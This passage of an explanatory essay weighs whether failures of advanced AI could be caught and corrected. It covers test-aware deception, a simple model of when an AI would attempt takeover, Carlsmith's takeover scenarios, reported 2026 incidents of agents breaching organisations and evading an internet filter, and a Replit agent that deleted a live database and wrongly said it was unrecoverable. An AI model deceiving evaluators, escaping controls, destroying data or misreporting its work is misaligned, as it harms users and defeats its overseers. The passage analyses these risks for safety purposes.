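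Gradual progress therefore helps only if people can learn and adapt faster than the systems change. The German plan in the French example was also a single try, and it succeeded. Having only one try doesn't make failure likely, although any failure would be permanent.

### If the failure is deliberate

The argument that there would be no second try is much stronger if an AI would fail by deliberately seizing control. A system that misunderstands its task may fail in tests much as it would in use, but one that wants power has a reason to behave well until it can take control. Yudkowsky compares testing such a system to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a thief could repay the ten and wait for the larger sum.

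Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous flaw. The flaw would show in 20% of tests if the system behaved naturally, and a sound system always passes. If every test comes back clean, the remaining chance of a flaw depends on whether a flawed system recognises tests and behaves well in them:

| How often a flawed system recognises a test | Chance of a flaw after 20 clean tests | After 200 clean tests |
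|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | Almost zero |
| Nine times in ten | 40% | 2% |
| Always | 50% | 50% |

The middle row illustrates the hope Marks described, that a clumsy deceiver gives itself away if people test it often enough. The bottom row is the situation Yudkowsky fears, in which no number of tests makes any difference. Evaluators already face a version of this problem. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, says that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. Running more tests is also difficult because evaluators sometimes get days instead of weeks and quickly hit usage limits.

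*Nobody knows how to reliably test for AI safety* raises a broader objection to tests in a "sandbox", a restricted setting where an AI can do no real harm. An AI that behaves well in a sandbox may behave differently once released, just as a child who behaves well under a parent's eye may behave differently at college. This can happen even if the AI isn't deceiving its testers, because freedom creates opportunities that the sandbox didn't offer.

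An AI planning a takeover might also get only one try, since people might shut it down if it failed. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and continuing to cooperate is worth $w$. The AI would attempt a takeover when its chance of success, $p$, exceeded $w$. If systems improve gradually, the first attempt would come when $p$ is just above $w$, so it would fail with probability about $1-w$.

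An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon has little to lose by acting. If $w$ is 0.1, it acts on a 10% chance of success, and people have a 90% chance of surviving the attempt and learning from it. An AI that loses little by waiting might have a $w$ of 0.9, which leaves people only a 10% chance of such a warning. The model assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. An overconfident AI would be more likely to fail and give people a warning. The model also assumes that a failed attempt does no irreversible harm.

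A takeover need not involve a single AI. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which people could lose control for good:

- One AI could take over without help. He thinks people should try to prevent any system from reaching this position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it.
- Several AIs could take over if they worked together. This is harder to avoid, because people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others.
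- Many AIs could seize power separately within a short period, perhaps because a war gave them all an opportunity. Cutting off communication between them would not prevent this.
- Many AIs could do so over a long period. People would have more time to notice and correct each case, so he considers this easier to avoid than a rapid series.

Only the case of a lone AI closely matches the usual picture of a critical try, but the others could be just as final. In those cases, the systems that people relied on to stop one another would all fail before anyone could correct the problem.

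Carlsmith also notes that further critical tries could follow the first. If each new system has an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through 100 systems without one is about 37%. Nobody could learn from a try that fails, but if people learn enough from each success to halve the risk from the next system, the total risk stays below 2% however many systems follow.

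### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work during a series of incidents with their AI systems. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models meant for release. The pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

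According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI had to stop again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had announced a wider pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with software tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was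 confident it had additional safeguards.

Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are good evidence that companies can still correct course after failures that don't kill anyone. The best example is the release OpenAI shelved in 2026 because of unsafe behaviour, since the company found the problem before the public could use the model. It also fits Marks's 2022 suggestion that many commercial uses of AI might depend on solving alignment problems. Christiano was more pessimistic and thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late.

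The pauses are much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they also expect people to survive the failures of weaker systems. In each case the company could still stop the training run or withhold the model. A company that could no longer do either would be in the same position as the engineers who lost Viking 1, even if it were willing to pause.

Stopping a system also does not repair it. OpenAI's agent got past the internet filter 23 days after the company lifted the hold on its largest training run. The incidents may have had different causes, but the measures OpenAI took in August did not prevent another escape from its controls. *AGI Ruin* warned that a problem suppressed by a first patch could return when the system became more capable.

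Even a long period without incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the repairs had worked or that the models had become better at detecting when they were being observed. Telling these apart would require tests that the models cannot distinguish from real use, or a way to examine their reasoning that does not depend on their behaviour.

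## Whether mistakes made at machine speed can be stopped in time

Superhuman AI has no accident record, but regulators and companies have published timelines of expensive mistakes that ordinary automated systems made at high speed. Those timelines show whether anyone detected the fault, decided what to do and acted before the harm became permanent.

| Case | Onset | Detection | Intervention | Damage |
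|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, May 6, 2010 | 2:32 p.m., when a very large automated sale began | 2:45:28 p.m., by the exchange's computers | Trading halt, at once, for five seconds | Over 20,000 trades at absurd prices, which the exchanges later cancelled |
| Knight Capital, August 1, 2012 | 9:30 a.m., after warnings from 8:01 | Around 9:30, when staff saw unexplained positions | About 10:15 | More than $460 million |
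| Replit database, July 2025 | An AI agent ran a destructive command | The user found out afterwards | The user restored an earlier copy | Temporary loss of a company's live data |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | July 8 | July 19, after an alert on June 27 about earlier activity | July 20 | A breach of Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13 |

The software in the two financial cases followed fixed rules and did not learn.

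### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the final report by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Investors were already nervous about Greek debt when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

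Tying sales to volume created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The 9% rule called for selling another 2,400 contracts in response to that trading alone, about twelve times the traders' net purchases.

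The price then fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the chairman of the company that runs the futures exchange. That drop of more than 1% was too fast for anyone to notice and respond to. The exchange's computers halted trading because the next trades would have set off a cascade of stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. In a hearing statement, the CFTC explained that the pause lets new orders arrive and restore the balance between buyers and sellers. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

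The halt interrupted the loop between falling prices and automatic selling before anyone knew the cause, but it did not correct the original mistake. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it kept selling for roughly another six minutes while prices rose. The regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation.

Buying interest increased during the five-second pause, and the regulators treat the pause as a success. Their advisory committee agreed, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee also warned that five seconds might be too short if important news broke. A single recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway.

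Other pauses made matters worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but the market as a whole stayed open, so buyers disappeared while sell orders kept arriving. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) discusses whether the New York Stock Exchange caused a similar problem by slowing trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Some people thought this had sent orders to places with even fewer buyers, and others thought it had helped.

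A halt therefore has to cover everyone who can keep the process going. The SEC drew that conclusion within weeks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes its new rule, which stopped trading in a share on all American exchanges for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. (Halts for the whole stock market already existed, but the fall had not been large enough to trigger them.)

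The exchanges could also undo some of the damage. After the market closed, they cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. An investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price got nothing back. During the crash, firms deciding whether to keep trading had considered, among other risks, that their trades might be cancelled. A firm that bought shares and quickly resold them could end up owing shares it didn't have if the exchange cancelled only the purchase. Traders are more likely to stay in a falling market if they know beforehand which trades will stand, and the SEC approved clearer rules that September.

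### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of American share trading, had no automatic stop on the system that failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that in late July 2012, a technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market missed one, and nobody checked his work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new orders switched it on. The old code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the code again. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. That server, later joined by others, turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

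Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $10 million a minute. The loss probably didn't grow evenly, but the average gives an idea of what it cost to leave the system running while staff looked for the fault.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account. They could not tell where it came from, because that account collected unmatched trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits they needed to compare the figures with. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so the figures were wrong. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the servers sending the orders.

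The technicians then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old code to handle orders on those servers as well, so more customer orders set off the same fault. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response when a fault appears just after an update.

The technicians had to understand the problem to repair it correctly, but they could have disconnected the system from the market first and searched for the cause afterwards. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedures to guide staff in such an emergency, and in particular no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

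The account where the trades collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, growing by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. At the same ratio of loss to positions, Knight would have lost around $140,000. The trading was too fast for people who first had to work out what was happening, but an automatic control could have stopped it in time.

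Knight did have enough time to fix the fault before the market opened and the trades that caused the loss began. From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the open, its computers sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the old code and reported an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

### When the system is an AI agent

Knight's faulty code repeated one kind of action, so a single numerical limit could have contained it. An AI agent can take many kinds of action, some of which do all their damage in one step.

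In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his own public account, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He learned of the deletion only afterwards. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

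Lemkin had practically no time to prevent the deletion, but he had much longer to prevent permanent loss because an earlier copy existed. He could have wasted that time if he had believed the agent's false statement and given up on the copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate live databases automatically from development databases. This protects data better than a faster warning would, because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

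The Hugging Face incident lasted days, not seconds. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. For the investigation, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

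According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained unintended access to the internet on July 8, three days before the breach began. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents with the breach and began to contain them. The correction time was therefore about 12 days, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. The attack died down before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and METR couldn't establish why.

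The volume of activity made it hard for people to follow. Someone reading one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 24 days to read 70,000. Even the investigators handed much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier chances to act. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and those on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the affected service offline and made repairs. It resumed the evaluations on July 7, and agents had internet access again the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one internal team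 had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' communication.

Both Knight and OpenAI had warnings before the worst damage, and in both cases the system kept running. Such warnings look clearer in hindsight, and a company that runs many evaluations will receive many alerts that lead to nothing. Faster monitoring would not have helped much if the people who received the alerts saw no reason to stop.

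Automatic monitoring might have made the reason more obvious. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on some records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself on an incident it already understood, and the test doesn't show how often the system would interrupt harmless work.

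### Where speed adds margin

Machines can also act in emergencies that are too fast for people, as automatic emergency braking does. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead, and that its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 42 kilometres an hour. A system that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops the car 7 metres short of the obstacle.

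Crash records show a benefit from braking without waiting for the driver to react. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared American cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes than similar cars without a warning, and cars that also braked automatically had 50% fewer. People who choose cars with safety equipment may drive more carefully, but that would not easily explain why cars that also braked had fewer crashes than cars that only warned.

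The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and hands back control. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn and could not have responded to a warning, but the system pulled his aircraft out of its dive. The designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. That order makes sense because pilots who don't trust a system will switch it off.

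Emergency braking, ground-collision avoidance and the five-second trading pause each have to recognise only one kind of danger, using a few measurements such as the distance to an obstacle, the height of the ground or the movement of a price. Each can then move to a known safe state without anyone first diagnosing the underlying problem. The safe states are a stationary car, an aircraft climbing with its wings level, and a briefly closed market.

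They also have a low cost of false alarms, which allows them to act on uncertain evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $H$ the harm that stopping would prevent, and $C$ the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

$$pH > (1-p)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose needlessly disconnecting Knight's system for ten minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business, while leaving a real fault running for ten minutes would have cost $100 million. Knight should then have disconnected it as soon as the chance of a real fault exceeded 1%. The chance was far higher than that with billions of dollars of unexplained shares in an account. The same reasoning supports stopping an AI evaluation early, since doing so usually only delays a test result.

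False alarms usually do some harm. In 2022 American regulators began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after drivers complained that their cars had braked for no reason on highways, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Trading halts can also create the panic they are meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both limits on January 4 and again on January 7, when the market was open for less than half an hour. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors have much less reason to rush when a pause lasts only five seconds.

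### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a safe response has to keep it flying. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down to prevent a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the nose is too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In 2018 and 2019, false readings set it off shortly after take-off, and 346 people died in two crashes. The F-16 system responds to an emergency by climbing with level wings, which is fairly safe even if the alarm is false, whereas pushing the nose down near the ground is dangerous unless the alarm is real.

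Switching off a faulty part can be just as dangerous. Europe lost its first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 after a number in the navigation software became too large for the space reserved for it. The designers had expected such errors to come from random equipment faults, so they programmed a faulty unit to shut down, assuming the backup would still be working. But the backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket swerved off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The official inquiry concluded that the units should have kept supplying their best estimates.

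In war, stopping a system over a false alarm can do as much harm as stopping a faulty one would prevent. An air-defence crew that switches off its system during a missile attack may save a friendly aircraft or may let a missile through. If losing the aircraft and letting the missile through are equally bad, then under the formula the crew should stop only when a real fault is more than 50% likely, and gathering that much evidence may take too long. Battlefields also have no equivalent of a trading halt, so a side that pauses has to do so alone.

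Even a perfect malfunction detector would miss some military mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state commits a hostile act it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without knowing that it has crossed an adversary's red line. An automatic stop might catch a weapon that fires because of a fault, but if the weapon works correctly and the state has misjudged how its adversary will see the attack, there is no fault to detect. The researchers also argue that automation can still give leaders more time if it processes information or relays their orders faster. In those uses, weapons still fire only on human orders.

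Whether an AI agent can be stopped safely depends on how far it has got with its task. An agent preparing a company's payments can stop at any point without harm. If someone stops it after it has sent half of them, only some suppliers will have been paid, and a careless restart could pay them twice. Database engineers avoid this problem by grouping changes into a "transaction", which the database either completes in full or undoes in full. E-mails and foreign bank transfers cannot be undone this way, so the best place for an automatic stop is just before the agent sends the first one.

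## Whether AI systems make the same mistakes everywhere

A company can stop its own AI agent just before it sends a payment, but this doesn't protect other companies whose agents have the same flaw. When organisations make mistakes independently, most keep working while one fails, and a person wrongly rejected by one bank or employer can try another. Algorithmic monoculture, or widespread reliance on similar models, could weaken both protections. How much it weakens them depends on how often different AI systems fail on the same cases, and on whether people with similar training do so less often.

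### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. This can happen in normal conditions, whereas the usual worry about monoculture is a rare shock, like a disease that destroys a field of identical crops.

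In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants, or it can use an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, one excellent and two equally ordinary. Each firm's staff rank the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 24% and last 16%. An algorithm does better, ranking that applicant first 66% of the time, second 21% and last 13%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so neither hires the excellent applicant in the 13% of cases where it ranks that applicant last.

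If both firms use their own staff, the firm that chooses first misses the strongest applicant 40% of the time. The other firm's staff then compare her with one ordinary applicant and choose wrongly 28% of the time (the 16% when they rank her last, plus half of the 24% when they rank her second). Both firms therefore miss her 0.40 × 0.28 = 11.2% of the time. The less accurate method gives the better result because the second firm judges the applicants independently.

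Each firm still has a reason to buy the algorithm, as its chances of hiring the excellent applicant show:

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 48.3% | 43.5% |

Switching to the algorithm improves a firm's chance of hiring her, whatever its rival does. But if both firms switch, each has a 43.5% chance, down from 44.4% when neither had switched. The chance that one of them hires her is highest, at 90.5%, when only one firm switches.

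Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap can arise however accurate the staff are, as long as two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses later must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others don't. In one that doesn't, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 applicants, a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its rival.

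The loss may also be small. It was about 4% in one of their examples, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone does better by sharing it. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that when each firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the firms together get at least half of the best possible total value. This assumes that no hire has negative value and that every source of advice is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one.

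They call the result reassuring, although losing half the value would be serious. The limit also applies to the total value of the people hired, so it doesn't protect a good applicant whom every firm rejects for the same reason.

### How much another opinion adds

The formula given earlier for the effective number of independent opinions comes from the variance of an average. Suppose $N$ reviewers each estimate the same quantity, their errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation $r$. The error in their average estimate has variance

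$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)r\right]$$

If the reviewers were independent, this would be $\sigma^2/N$. The number of independent reviewers who would do equally well is therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Ten reviewers count as about 3.6 independent reviewers at a correlation of $r = 0.2$ and about 1.3 at $r = 0.77$. Adding more soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent reviewers, $N_{\text{eff}}$, can never exceed $1/r$, which is 5 at $r = 0.2$ and 1.3 at $r = 0.77$.

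Many safety checks need only one reviewer to notice the danger, so they don't average opinions. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous cases. The chance that both miss a given case is $0.01 + 0.09r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their misses. That is 1% if they are independent, 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2 and 7.9% at 0.77. At a correlation of 0.77, the second reviewer catches only about a fifth of what the first one missed.

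### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements. It compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models, most questions had ten answer choices, and pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

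Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. This suggests that better models may not be good checks on one another. Part of the agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on them more often than chance. And where the answer key is mistaken, accurate models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

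Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with real CVs and job descriptions and 20 models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but it did not make the firms' decisions independent. (Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.)

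Applicants who are wrongly rejected can apply elsewhere, but in the simulation this helped less when firms shared a model. Applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used one model. However, firms made their best hires with the newest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this disadvantage.

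The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro. He took 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, but leaving out the questions where this seemed most likely barely changed the result. All three models are older, and newer ones may differ.

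Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but he took that range from earlier research and did not measure it on the same questions. His method could also account for part of the gap. He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question because they knew nothing about the topics would have perfectly correlated errors. Forecasters who know little make similar errors for the same reason, and these models were much less accurate than the Metaculus community.

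He also found that the models' biases by topic resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. The comparison covers only five topics, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that models may have learned some of their shared mistakes from people.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested whether a group of AI traders is more accurate than a single one. In their simulated markets, ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%, and increasing the number of copies from five to 40 made no clear difference. Errors were less correlated between models from different families, at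 0.40.

They traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards preferred answers. In one larger model, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. A single user would therefore want the change, even though it makes additional copies less useful as checks. The questions had only two possible answers and were about popular misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on other tasks.

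None of the three studies measured how often different individuals get the same questions wrong. They show that using several models adds less protection than the number of models suggests, but not that models are more alike than the people they would replace.

### Shared flaws or hard questions

Models can also fail together just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 5% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each half. Across the whole test, each model gets 25% of the questions wrong, and both get the same 10.25% wrong, compared with the 6.25% expected if their errors were independent overall. Their errors have a correlation of 0.21 without any shared flaw.

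Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. For the set of about 70 models, the excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. In the larger set, some of it remained and seemed to vary with who had built the models. Two of the three were qualifying their own earlier work, since Raghavan had helped write the original theory and Garg the study by Kim and colleagues.

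But analysts have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the analysis will miss the monoculture it was meant to detect. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of difficulty and ability can account for any amount of agreement between AI models without monoculture.

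If two models both miss a tumour, it doesn't help a patient who needed a second opinion to learn that the scan was difficult. The reason for a shared error matters more when comparing machines with people, because people struggle with hard scans too. A hospital deciding whether to replace its second radiologist with software needs to know which errors the first reader, the second radiologist and the software make on the same scans.

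The remedy for shared errors also depends on their cause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by random choices during training from those caused by missing data. A vendor can reduce the first kind by training a separate copy for each customer on the same data, since the copies may make mistakes about different people. Training separate copies doesn't help when the data lack the relevant cases. If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may reject the same qualified people. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%.

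### Traders that don't follow the crowd

People also make correlated errors by copying one another, and AI systems might do this less. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, published by the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herding, using language models as the traders. Each trader receives private information about an asset, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. Traders herd when they ignore their private information and follow the others.

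The AI traders relied mostly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding.

This is good evidence that AI doesn't always make crowds more alike, but it covers only one cause of shared error. The experimenters gave the traders different private information. In a real market, thousands of copies of one model might read the same news report and misunderstand it in the same way, without seeing what the others did. Hansen and Lee also found that they could induce the AI traders to herd when herding was the most profitable choice, and that the models had inherited some human biases.

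*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found more of those biases in a simulated market. Its AI traders expected recent price movements to continue and, like many human investors, tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it. Changing their instructions could weaken these habits. That makes the habits easier to correct than those of thousands of separate investors, but one badly written instruction could also affect every AI trader that receives it.

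Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that adding more agents cannot dilute the risk from a model they all share. (Lee also worked on the herding experiments.) The variance formula above gives the same result, since the error of the average never falls below $r\sigma^2$ however large $N$ is. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove this risk. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it doesn't show how large the risk is.

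### Four failures in practice

Outside simulations, the best-documented shared failures involve older software. None of these four was a failure of modern AI:

| System | Shared flaw | How long it lasted | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, worldwide | A faulty update to security software | 78 minutes in July 2024 | About 8.5 million computers |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Automatic findings of benefit fraud | 2013 to 2015 | About 34,000 wrong automatic findings |
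| Robodebt, Australia | Annual income spread evenly over the year | 2015 to 2019 | Unlawful debts for about 433,000 people |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | Accounting errors treated as missing money | Prosecutions from 1999 to 2015 | More than 900 convictions |

On July 19, 2024, the computer security company CrowdStrike sent out a software update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The company later found that the update supplied 21 values to a program designed to take 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could no longer start up to receive the repair. The Viking 1 lander had similarly become unable to receive a correction, but technicians could reach the crashed computers and fix them by hand. About 99% were working again after ten days.

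CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. If the company had first sent it to 1% of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since begun to release such updates in stages. Staged release works well for flaws that are obvious immediately, but it would have done less to stop the other three failures, because their wrong results looked plausible.

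Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013. When records seemed to conflict, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and it could record fraud if no answer arrived within ten days. People then had to repay their benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fully automatic ones were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff. The two groups of cases may have differed, but staff involvement did not make the process reliable. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015 and finished its review in 2017. By then it had taken money from people's wages and tax refunds.

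Robodebt spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging gave an income of 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits. Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars in this way and had collected about 751 million.

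People could find this mistake without inspecting a complicated model. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, according to the 2023 report of the royal commission that investigated the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal later ruled against debts based on the method. The department neither appealed against those rulings nor changed the scheme, so people who complained could win while everyone else continued to receive demands. Case-by-case appeals can correct independent mistakes, but correcting a shared mistake requires someone to apply the ruling to every case.

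Michigan claimants who sued over MiDAS said it had spread quarterly earnings in much the same way. If so, two governments made nearly the same mistake without sharing any software.

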